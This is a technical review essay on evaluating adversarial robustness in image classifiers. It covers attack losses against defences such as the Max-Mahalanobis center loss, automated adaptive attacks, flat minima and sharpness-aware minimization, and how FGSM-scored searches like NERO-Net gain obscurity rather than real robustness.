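SPSA reduced the MNIST logit-squeezing network's accuracy to 54.1%. That is lower than the 70.6% under default PGD, which is a warning sign, but still far above 5.0%, so SPSA did not expose the problem. A bumpy loss surface obstructs estimated gradients as well as exact ones, so a decent score under SPSA would not be enough to show that a TaylorGLO network is robust.

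Adversarial logit pairing kept some robustness on the two smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10 it finished at 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for adversarial training on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked images, the best result without the penalty. Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure whether this gain was real or whether a stronger attack would remove it. The two losses that never used attacked images ended near zero on all three datasets.

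### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, started from the common complaint that cross-entropy keeps falling as a network's features move further out, so training spreads them thinly over a huge space. They thought robust learning needs many training examples close together, and designed a loss to group them that way.

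Their loss doesn't use softmax during training. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector z, and each class y has a fixed target point μ_y in the same space. Training minimises

½ ‖z − μ_y‖²,

half the squared distance between the features and the target point for the correct class. The network's answer is the class with the nearest target point. All the target points are the same distance from the origin, 10 in their experiments, and as far apart in angle as possible. Like Baikal, this loss has its minimum at a finite place, so nothing is gained by pushing the features further out.

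On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-32 trained this way kept 24.8% accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD and 26.6% under the targeted version. Training with cross-entropy gave 3.6% and at most 1%. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, 92.7% against 92.9%.

Pang and colleagues had used the new loss in place of cross-entropy in their attacks. They ran PGD from several random starts and found that 100 or 200 steps reduced accuracy no more than 50 did. Accuracy was higher under SPSA than under PGD, as expected when gradients are reliable, and the gap shrank as they gave SPSA more samples. They concluded from these checks that the robustness was real.

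Tramèr and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then reduced the accuracy to under 0.5% at nearly the same budget (0.031). They had chosen this defence as a strong example of those that replace cross-entropy. As with any defence that changes the training loss, they first guessed that cross-entropy would work poorly as the attack loss.

The logits supported that guess, since the largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The geometry of the target points explains these values if the logits are negative squared distances. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two target points is 2 × 10² × (1 + 1/9), or about 222. An image whose features exactly match the correct target point therefore has a logit of 0 for the correct class and about −222 for every other class. Softmax turns −222 into a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶, so the cross-entropy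 gradient rounds to zero.

Dividing the logits by a large constant should fix that, but it only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped softmax and minimised ‖z − μᵢ‖² for each wrong class i in turn, which moves the features straight towards that class's target point. This attack lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

#### Why the first adaptive attack fell short

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper contained no analysis of adaptive attacks. The current version does contain one, so they may have been looking at an earlier version. That still leaves the question of why Pang and colleagues' own adaptive attack failed on about a quarter of the images.

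The geometry suggests why the untargeted attack could fail. The attack maximised ½‖z − μ_y‖², which pushes the features away from the correct target point but not towards any other. Suppose the features start on the correct point and move directly outwards, to twice the distance from the origin. The loss rises from 0 to 50, but the classification doesn't change, because the squared distance is 100 to the correct point and about 544 to every other point. Halfway between two target points, where the classification is about to change, the loss is only about 28, so an attacker can reach a higher loss without causing an error.

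Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser could maximise it without fooling the network. Baikal's problem is different, because its gradient can point towards higher confidence, but in both cases the training loss makes a bad attack loss.

The targeted attack is harder to explain. Pang and colleagues minimised ½‖z − μ_t‖² for a target class t, which is the successful attack's formula apart from the factor of a half. The main visible difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class. Athalye and colleagues likewise recommend counting the best attack on each image. If an attack on each of nine target classes failed on 26.6% of images, and the failures were independent, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. The failures surely aren't independent, since some images are harder to attack than others, but trying all nine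 classes could plausibly account for most of the gap. This is a guess, because Tramèr and colleagues don't report the effect of each change separately.

They concluded that when a defence changes the training loss, "the loss function used to attack should always be studied carefully". Pang and colleagues did study the attack loss, but their result still didn't hold up.

Pang and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training. Under 50-step untargeted PGD, this raised robust accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5% in one setup and from 53.9% to 55.0% in another. Tramèr and colleagues report no attack on these combined networks. The first network's result looks suspicious because doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 reduced its accuracy only from 53.5% to 45.1%, while its cross-entropy counterpart fell from 47.8% to 16.0%.

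### Evolving the attacker's loss

People designed each of the attacks so far after studying one defence closely. Xia and colleagues instead used a search to design the attacker's loss. Their method, AutoLoss-AR, uses genetic programming, as GLO does, but scores each formula by how well it breaks networks that others have already trained.

Each formula is a tree of up to 25 levels. The leaves are the logits, the correct label, and the constants 0 and 1. The operations include addition, multiplication, exponentials, maximum and softmax. The search keeps a population of 100 formulas for 50 generations. To score a formula, it runs ten-step PGD on 1,000 images with that formula as the loss and counts the errors. Xia and colleagues then tested the best formulas with 100 steps on the full test set.

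The gains of 0.2 to 1.6 points on ten adversarially trained networks are for the best evolved loss compared with three hand-made losses (cross-entropy, DLR and a Carlini–Wagner loss). A single search was less dependable. Of 90 searches, 15 on each of six of the networks, 65 beat the best hand-made loss.

Five simplified formulas also worked on seven networks not used in the search. At perturbation budgets of 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, the best of them beat the best hand-made loss by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Only three of 210 measurements were worse than the hand-made result.

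One of the better formulas is

exp(−max softmax(z + 2·softmax(5z))),

where z stands for the logits. The inner softmax picks out the leading class and adds up to 2 to its logit. The rest of the formula is large when the highest resulting probability is small, so an attacker who maximises it pulls down whichever class is ahead. The correct label doesn't appear anywhere. It isn't needed at the start, because on a correctly classified image the leading class is the correct one.

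An attacker who maximised the TaylorGLO loss published for AllCNN-C would get nearly the opposite result, because that loss rises as the network concentrates its probability on one class. If the published coefficients are right, the attacker could get a sensible attack just by changing the loss's sign.

Xia and colleagues plotted the losses around individual images to see why the evolved losses worked. In some cases, cross-entropy was highest at an image that the network still classified correctly. In others, the hand-made loss peaked at an image that the network misclassified, but PGD didn't reach it, and the evolved loss gave PGD an easier path.

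These gains are over PGD and APGD with single losses, not over full AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. On a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with additional unlabelled images, accuracy was 61.87% under PGD on cross-entropy, 60.60% with the best hand-made loss, and 59.80% with the best evolved loss. A separate study measured 59.53% under AutoAttack. In this rough comparison, the evolved loss closed most of the gap between the best hand-made loss and AutoAttack.

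### Automating the whole attack

The separate study, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), describes a tool that searches over much more than the loss. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing operations that block gradients. It then picks an attack algorithm, its settings and a loss, which may be targeted or untargeted and may use logits or probabilities. To choose, it tries 64 combinations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. It then looks for a second attack that works on the images the first one failed on, and then a third.

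They tested 24 defences. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for some of them.

| Defence | Budget | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, extra unlabelled images | 8/255 | 59.53 | 59.51 |
| Adversarial training, weighted examples | 0.031 | 59.64 | 59.56 |
| Defensive distillation | 4/255 | 2.85 | 2.71 |
| Discontinuous activation | 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 |
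| Discontinuous activation with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 |
| Detector that rejects suspicious inputs | 0.03 | 77.64 | 26.87 |

The two largest drops needed extra computation. With the normal time limit, the search left the adversarially trained network with the discontinuous activation at 63.56%, so an automated adaptive attack that stops early can miss almost all the adversarial examples a longer search would find.

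On five leading adversarially trained networks, the search never brought accuracy more than 0.08 points below the level AutoAttack reached. Yao and colleagues explain that all the attacks it found for these networks were variants of APGD, which AutoAttack already contains, and that the networks had better training procedures rather than a new kind of defence that needed its own attack. The big gains came on networks with unusual components, such as detectors, randomness or operations that spoil gradients.

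Apart from adversarial training, defensive distillation is the only defence in the table that changes nothing but the training, and AutoAttack had already broken it. That is mildly encouraging for anyone testing an evolved loss, since the standard attack might be enough, but one case is weak evidence.

Across all the defences, the search selected cross-entropy less often than DLR or a margin loss. Yao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training with cross-entropy may make a network robust specifically to attacks that use cross-entropy. When they removed the choice of loss from the search, its score on their first group of defences fell by 3% on average.

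Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Yao and colleagues agree that inventing a new type of attack still takes an expert, and claim only to automate the trial and error. Their results are consistent with this. Against one detector, Tramèr and colleagues' handmade attack left 0% robust accuracy, while the automated search left 3.07%. In another test, Yao and colleagues excluded from the search an attack known to break the network. The search found a substitute that left 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the known attack.

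Language models can now attempt the expert's part too. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, built an agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Coding agents have improved a lot since these March 2025 results, so current ones would probably do far better.

### Newer evaluation methods

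Recent work has mostly reduced the computation needed for evaluation. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that running AutoAttack on the two best CIFAR-10 networks takes about 115 and 177 hours on a single graphics processor. The paper's attack lets the image leave the allowed box for part of the search and then pulls it back in, which helps the search escape poor solutions. Success is always measured against the original budget. The attack lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of 105 robust networks, with about a sixteenth of the gradient computations.

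The differences were small, mostly under 0.3 points. Pan and colleagues took 18 images that one network misclassified only under their attack and ran AutoAttack on them with 100 different random seeds. For ten of the images, AutoAttack failed in every run.

They also ran AutoAttack's components separately on two of these networks. Accuracy under attack was 70.36% and 70.05% with APGD on cross-entropy, and 67.78% and 67.35% with APGD on the targeted DLR loss. Changing the loss and trying several target classes therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, far more than the new search method did.

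Shortcuts in an evaluation can also inflate robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of 100 and left out FAB to save computation, and its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise warns that results are sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of working within a fixed budget.

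### What a test of TaylorGLO would need

For adversarially trained networks, a better attack loss usually changes the result by a point or two, which can reorder a leaderboard but doesn't change whether a network is robust. In contrast, a different attack removed nearly all of the apparent robustness from the center loss.

It's hard to predict which change to an attack will matter. Logit squeezing collapsed under larger steps and many restarts, even though the attack loss was still cross-entropy. The center loss had passed tests with more steps and several restarts, but collapsed when the attack targeted each wrong class directly. The label-smoothed Wide ResNet's accuracy barely changed under a margin loss but fell to almost nothing with more varied starting points. A convincing test of a TaylorGLO network would have to vary the attack loss, the target class, the step size, the number of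 steps and the starting points. An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every combination.

These results don't prove that TaylorGLO would fail such a test. The losses in these defences weren't evolved, and they shape a network's outputs in different ways. Logit squeezing shrinks the logits, while the center loss produces gaps of around 200. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also claim only that their networks are more robust than ones trained with cross-entropy, which could be true even if a strong attack reduced their accuracy to a few percent. But losses that never use attacked images have a poor enough record that a large gain under FGSM shouldn't count for much until someone has tried a stronger attack.

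## Flat minima as an explanation of robustness

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen attribute TaylorGLO's robustness to flat minima, which are trained solutions that keep working when the weights change slightly. This could explain why a network became more robust without becoming more accurate, as Wide ResNet 28-5 seemed to. But an attacker changes the pixels, not the weights, so the explanation holds only if tolerance to small weight changes also makes a network more tolerant of pixel changes.

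### The accuracy basins

Gonzalez picked a random direction in the weight space of a trained AllCNN-C, moved the weights along it in small steps, and measured test accuracy at each step. Accuracy stayed high in a region around the trained weights, which Gonzalez calls an accuracy basin. This basin was flatter with TaylorGLO than with cross-entropy, and widest and flattest with the loss evolved against FGSM.

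The order of the three basins therefore matches the order of the three FGSM scores. Gonzalez writes that the networks resist attacks "presumably because of the flatter basins", and the evidence supports nothing stronger than "presumably". It consists of three losses on one architecture, compared along a single random direction, though an earlier plot of two of the losses used two. Neither work gives the widths as numbers or plots a basin for Wide ResNet 28-5, the network that most needs explaining.

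Plots like these can mislead. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) includes similar plots for adversarially trained networks. Training with small batches or the Adam optimiser made a network more robust, but its minimum looked less flat. Adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training, produced a minimum that looked flat along random directions but very sharp along directions chosen to increase the loss.

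### Why the size of the weights matters

The TaylorGLO networks also had larger weights. The overall weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) was 37.3 for AllCNN-C with TaylorGLO and 23.4 with cross-entropy. With Cutout, the norms were 40.9 and 23.2.

A weight change of length 1 is 4.3% of the cross-entropy network's norm but 2.7% of the TaylorGLO network's. A test that changes both networks' weights by the same amount therefore disturbs the TaylorGLO network less, relative to its norm. Some common measures of flatness do this, including one in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), which averages the loss over random noise with the same spread on every weight.

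Measures of curvature have the same problem. Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of one adversarially trained network without affecting its robustness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction, fell from 1,990 to 505 when they doubled the weights and rose to 7,936 when they halved them. These changes are almost exactly the factor of four expected when the rescaling leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

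Gonzalez dealt with this by normalising each random direction filter by filter, where a filter is the small set of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. Each filter's part of the direction has the same norm as the filter, so a full step has a norm of about 37 for the TaylorGLO network and about 23 for the cross-entropy network. The wider TaylorGLO basin is therefore not just a result of larger weights. Plotting accuracy instead of loss also helps, because accuracy doesn't depend on how confident the network is.

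Filter normalisation isn't a complete fix. If one filter is multiplied by ten and the weights applied to its output are divided by ten, a network with the usual ReLU activations computes the same function. But the random direction still spreads its noise evenly over the next layer, so the shrunken weights now get about ten times as much noise relative to their size. How evenly sized a network's weights are can therefore affect its basin, and the two losses differ in this respect too. Gonzalez found that cross-entropy gave a Laplace distribution, with many weights near zero and a few large ones, while TaylorGLO gave a normal distribution.

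### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

Stability under weight changes and stability under input changes are separate properties, but in one simple case they are closely linked. Suppose a network's first layer is fully connected and computes Wx from the image x. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the layer computes

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ.

If someone adds E to the weights instead, it computes

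(W + E)x = Wx + Ex.

The results are identical whenever Ex = Wδ, and one weight change that satisfies this is

E = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²,

because xᵀx = ‖x‖². The later layers then receive exactly the same numbers, so the loss on this image is the same either way. The size of the weight change is also limited:

‖E‖ / ‖W‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖.

An attack that changes an image by some percentage is therefore equivalent to changing the first layer by at most that percentage. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 6%. If no 6% change to a network's first layer raised its loss on an image, the network would be safe from every such attack on that image.

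An ordinary flat minimum does not provide this much. E depends on the image, so an attacker effectively gets a different weight change for each one. Tests of flatness usually apply one weight change to a whole set of images and average the results, but a change that ruins the network's answer on one image may have no effect on another.

Random weight changes also have much less effect than worst-case changes of the same length. For a unit with 3,072 inputs, the worst-case change moves the output about 55 times as far as a typical random one (55 is the square root of 3,072). A random change as large as the unit's own weights therefore moves the output only about as far as a worst-case change 2% as large as the weights. Even the largest random change in a basin plot could have less effect than the 6% change available to an attacker.

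The equivalence does not hold for convolutional layers, which all the networks in the FGSM tests use. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and the network applies the same 27 at all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 image. To reproduce an arbitrary pixel change, a change to the 27 weights would have to satisfy 1,024 equations, which is generally impossible.

### Moving the argument to the last layer

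*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) avoids the convolution problem by applying the argument to the last layer, which is fully connected in most classifiers. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, which the last layer turns into logits. A change in the features can then be rewritten as a change in the last layer's weights.

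The attacker controls pixels rather than features, so the argument also needs a limit on how fast the features can change with the pixels. Walter and colleagues call this limit L. They derive a distance within which changes to an image's pixels can raise the loss by no more than a chosen amount. The distance grows as the last layer gets flatter, but even a perfectly flat last layer gives only a finite distance, which shrinks with the square of L. Flatness in the last layer does not reduce L, and a network with a large L can be easy to fool however flat its last layer is.

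The derivation also wrongly assumes that the loss has no slope at a minimum, so that only its curvature matters. Opazo (2026) identified this mistake in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. Training brings the average slope over the whole dataset to zero, but the slopes for individual images can still be large and cancel out.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1. Two have the label 1 and one has the label 0, so the best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by about 0.0023. The published formula gives an upper bound of 0.000011 for this rise, less than 1/200 of the actual rise.

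The missing slope term matters in real networks too. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, Opazo changed the features of 2,048 test images by 0.1% in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The slope's median contribution was 10.6 times that of the curvature term in the published formula. A corrected bound that includes both terms held in every test. This bound covers changes to the features, so applying it to pixels still requires a value for L.

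### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Flatness can also be misleading because of confidence. Walter and colleagues multiply the curvature of the last layer by its squared weight norm, to compensate for weight scale. For a single image, the result is

‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where w is the last layer's weights, φ the features and pⱼ the probability of class j. The sum covers all the classes, and the correct label doesn't appear anywhere. A network that confidently calls a cat a ship therefore looks just as flat as one that confidently calls it a cat, if the features and probabilities are otherwise the same size.

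In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) had already studied how adversarial examples relate to this kind of flatness. In the 2025 paper, they measured the curvature at each step of ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255. It peaked around the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high, as the attack moved the image into a flat region where the network confidently misclassified it.

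They also multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant, which flattens the loss around confidently classified images but doesn't change any decision. With a factor of 50, the loss hardly moved for most of an attack and then rose sharply. The scaling didn't remove any adversarial examples, so this kind of flatness can increase without any gain in robust accuracy.

This is a problem for the usual account of TaylorGLO, in which lower confidence accompanies flatter minima, because the two conflict under this measure. With ten classes and equal wrong-class probabilities, the confidence sum is 0.002 when the target probability is 0.999, but 0.85, more than 400 times as large, at Baikal's minimum, where the target probability is 0.32. Unless its weights or features were much smaller, the less confident network would be measured as much sharper.

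Gonzalez's basins don't contradict this, because Gonzalez measured accuracy over the whole network. But studies that measure flatness by the curvature of the loss aren't evidence for those basins.

Another weakness of the measure also involves weight norms. Adding the same numbers to every class's weights in the last layer shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but Opazo showed that it can make the measure arbitrarily large. Even the common convention of fixing one class's weights at zero doubles the measure on average, compared with centring the weights so that they average zero over the classes.

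### Sharpness-aware minimization

A more direct way to test the explanation is to train networks to find flat minima and then attack them. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this by training the network to have a low loss even after a harmful change to its weights. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w, and move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to w′ = w + ρg/‖g‖.
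2. Compute the gradient at w′, return to w, and update the original weights with that gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w′), where η is the learning rate.

This closely resembles adversarial training, except that SAM attacks the weights instead of the images. Each SAM update requires two gradients, so training takes about twice the usual computation, compared with about ten times the usual computation for adversarial training with ten attack steps.

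Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained an 18-layer preactivation ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ten-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, at two per-pixel perturbation limits.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
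| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

SAM raised accuracy under attack by 16.5 points at a budget of 1/255 without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. At 2/255 the gain fell to 6.7 points, and the network classified fewer than one in six images correctly. Adversarial training at 1/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.9 points and made the network far more robust than SAM did at both budgets.

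Ten PGD steps is a fairly weak test, but a follow-up, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), used AutoAttack. It limited the attack's L2 distance, which is the length of the whole change, to 32/255. This is a small budget, since changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total length about 14 times as great.

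| Dataset | Standard training | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | Adversarial training (L2, 128/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.7 | 51.8 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 57.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.5 | 10.3 | 32.8 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM's lead over standard training at this budget grew from 17.1 points under PGD to 20.1 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Label smoothing, by contrast, lost nearly all its apparent robustness under stronger attacks. SAM's gain at small budgets is therefore probably real.

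The size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up, though. The standard networks in the table were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With Adam, standard training reached only 13.9% on CIFAR-10, so switching from Adam to SGD helped almost as much as switching from SGD to SAM. Zhang and colleagues report in their introduction an improvement from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the 3.4% is for Adam. On a Wide ResNet the gain was only 2.4 points, although SAM may have been used at a mild setting there, since the matching ResNet figure is the one for ρ = 0.1. The tables also give inconsistent figures for CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.3, with 47.8% in one place and 57.8% in another.

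Neither group attacked its SAM image classifiers at 8/255 per pixel. But a larger budget cannot raise true robust accuracy, so Wei and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network can't exceed 15.6% at 8/255. Its accuracy fell by about 40 points when the budget doubled from 1/255 to 2/255, so it would probably be close to zero at 8/255.

#### Does flatness cause the gain?

Both groups explain the result with a simplified model. Each image has one reliable feature, which matches the label with probability p and which small attacks can't flip. It also has d weak features, each of which equals the label times a small number η (no longer the learning rate) plus random noise. Robustness depends on how much weight the classifier puts on the reliable feature compared with the weak ones. With standard training, that relative weight is

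log(p/(1 − p)) / (2η).

Adversarial training with budget ε replaces η with η − ε, so a budget of η/2 doubles the weight. According to Wei and colleagues, SAM multiplies the weight by only about 1 + ⅔ρ² when ρ is small.

Even that overstates SAM's effect, because the proof replaces a factor of exp(−w²/2d) with exp(−w²). Restoring the original factor changes the result to about 1 + ρ²/(3d). With 100 weak features and ρ = 1, SAM would increase the weight by 0.3%, not 67%. The model still predicts that SAM helps, but by far too little to explain a 20-point gain.

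The experiments don't isolate flatness as the cause either. SAM changes the whole course of training, and the robustness of the resulting networks could come from something else that changes with it, such as how sensitive the features are to changes in the pixels. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to measure flatness and feature sensitivity in the same networks and see which better predicts accuracy under AutoAttack.

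### Flatness within adversarial training

The strongest correlation between flatness and robustness comes from networks already trained on adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness of the robust loss, the cross-entropy on adversarial examples. They changed the weights at random by up to half each layer's norm, made new adversarial examples for the changed network, and recorded how much the robust loss rose. Measuring the change relative to each layer's norm avoids the problem of weight scale.

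Across many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, networks with a flatter robust loss also tended to have a lower robust loss, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.54 when flatness was measured with worst-case weight changes, which were kept much smaller. The robust loss also became less flat as the networks began to overfit to the attacks.

Flatness was less closely linked to actual errors. The table gives the error rate under AutoAttack at 8/255 and the average rise in robust loss, where a smaller rise means a flatter minimum.

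| Change to adversarial training | Error under attack (%) | Rise in robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 1.21 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 0.65 |
| SiLU activation | 60.0 | 1.71 |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 58.6 | 0.28 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 0.32 |

Label smoothing made the minimum almost twice as flat but lowered the error by only 1.6 points. The SiLU activation made the minimum sharper, yet lowered the error slightly more than label smoothing did. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest minimum of the five, but its error was almost ten points higher than the error with extra images. Part of the 0.85 correlation may also reflect confidence, because a network that is less confident in its wrong answers has a lower robust loss without making fewer mistakes.

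These results don't carry over to TaylorGLO. Gonzalez measured the basins on unaltered images, and Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness on such images "*cannot* be expected to correlate with robustness".

### What flatness could still explain

Training that seeks flat minima, as SAM does, can make a network harder to fool at perturbation budgets of around 1/255, though flatness itself may not be the cause. Among adversarially trained networks, a flat robust loss is a useful sign that robustness will carry over to new images. However, a flat minimum does not guarantee robustness, because a network at such a minimum can still have adversarial examples close to its inputs.

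Even the modest version doesn't fit TaylorGLO's results well. The smallest FGSM budget Gonzalez plotted was either 12.75/255 or roughly 3/255, depending on the pixel scale. Both exceed 2/255, where SAM's gain had already shrunk to under seven points. If TaylorGLO has a large advantage at these budgets, either flatness helps it much more than it appears to help SAM, or the advantage has another cause, such as a misdirected attack.

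Training AllCNN-C with cross-entropy and SAM would help decide between these explanations. If the SAM network had a basin as wide as the TaylorGLO network's but did much worse than it under a correctly aimed FGSM attack, flatness could not be the main reason for TaylorGLO's score. AutoAttack at 1/255 and 2/255 would show whether either network had gained any real robustness.

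## NERO-Net: evolving architectures with FGSM as the score

Nobody has published a strong attack on the TaylorGLO loss that Gonzalez evolved against FGSM, but the winning network from a similar search has been tested with one. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) evolved a network's architecture instead of its loss. They also trained every candidate on unaltered images and made accuracy under FGSM part of the score. After longer standard training, the winning network kept 47.88% of its correct answers under FGSM and 0.13% under 20-step PGD.

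### How the search scores a network

Each of the five runs starts from NSGA-Net, a small network found by an earlier evolutionary search. In every generation, the search makes four mutated copies of the current best network, trains them on CIFAR-10 and keeps the best. Mutations add, copy, remove or reconnect layers. They can also change the optimiser and the learning rate, so a candidate may score higher because of better training rather than a better architecture. A run covers 100 generations, and no candidate trains for more than 30 minutes.

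The search then tests the candidate on 3,500 images that it held back from training. C is the share that the network classifies correctly. FGSM attacks only those images, with a budget of 8/255, and A is the share of them that the network still gets right. The fitness is

F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A).

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is very low. Valentim and colleagues set β to 4, which gives C 16/17 of the weight. The best network in any run had C = 0.8749 and A = 0.3325, so its fitness was

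F = 17 × 0.8749 × 0.3325 / (0.8749 + 16 × 0.3325) = 4.945 / 6.195 = 0.798.

Near these values, one extra point of clean accuracy raises the score about as much as 2.3 extra points of accuracy under attack. When accuracy under attack (A) is less than a quarter of clean accuracy (C), an extra point of A raises the score more than an extra point of C.

The formula is adapted from the harmonic robustness score in *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), but in the original a large β favours accuracy under attack. With β = 4, the same network would score 0.345 on the original formula.

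During a warm-up phase, the fitness is C alone, so the search has working classifiers before robustness starts to count. The search switches permanently to the combined formula once the population's average fitness reaches 0.80, which took 29 generations in the slowest run.

As another safeguard, the search penalises any network that predicts one class for more than 90% of images, and skips the attack. A network that labels every image "cat" is right on a tenth of them, and no attack can change its predictions, so C = 0.10 and A = 1. Without the penalty, its fitness would be 0.106, which is low but still higher than the 0.077 of a network with 80% clean accuracy that keeps only 0.5% of its correct predictions under FGSM. The search also applies the penalty and skips the attack if the training loss becomes infinite or undefined.

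### What the winner could withstand

Valentim and colleagues retrained the winning architecture on all 50,000 training images for 350 epochs, and gave NSGA-Net the same training for comparison. They also trained both networks adversarially, using 7-step PGD. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The attack columns give the percentage of initially correct answers that stayed correct under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

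| Training | Network | Accuracy, no attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | NSGA-Net | 95.55 | 39.73 | 0.00 | Not run |
| Standard | NERO-Net | 93.47 | 47.88 | 0.13 | Not run |
| Adversarial | NSGA-Net | 84.89 | 64.93 | 50.75 | 47.13 |
| Adversarial | NERO-Net | 84.08 | 60.09 | 44.69 | 40.40 |

The missing AutoAttack results hardly matter for the network with standard training, because it already has almost no robustness to PGD. Valentim and colleagues themselves say that calling it robust would be misleading.

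With adversarial training, NERO-Net was less accurate under AutoAttack than NSGA-Net, the network it evolved from. The abstract reports 40% "overall accuracy" under AutoAttack, but that figure leaves out images that NERO-Net got wrong before the attack. Counting all test images, its accuracy is 33.96%, against about 40% for NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training settings suited NSGA-Net better because it is smaller, with 3.37 million parameters to NERO-Net's 26.72 million.

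NERO-Net's score is only slightly higher than NSGA-Net's even by the search's own formula, at 0.885 versus 0.883 with the standard-training results. Its gain under FGSM almost exactly offsets its loss of clean accuracy.

The evolved network did better against attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, which limits the overall size of the change across all pixels and is a milder test than 8/255 per pixel. With standard training, 8.69% of its correct answers stayed correct under 20-step PGD, compared with 0.28% for NSGA-Net. With adversarial training, 70.98% stayed correct under two of AutoAttack's components, compared with 60.79%. The advantage with adversarial training looks real, although the search never selected for it.

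### Better at hiding adversarial examples

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk that the attack measures. The term describes what happened under FGSM. A very obscure model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. A search scored only on the measured risk can improve its score either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for the attack to find.

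Across all test images, accuracy under FGSM was 44.76% for NERO-Net and 37.97% for NSGA-Net, a gain of 6.79 points. Under PGD, accuracy was only about 0.12% for NERO-Net and 0% for NSGA-Net, so true robust accuracy rose by at most about 0.12 points. Roughly 98% or more of the gain under FGSM therefore came from obscurity, with FGSM failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

FGSM's full step missed adversarial examples that PGD found. A misdirected attack might explain the TaylorGLO result, but it can't explain this one, because Valentim and colleagues define FGSM with the gradient of cross-entropy, which points the right way for a small enough step.

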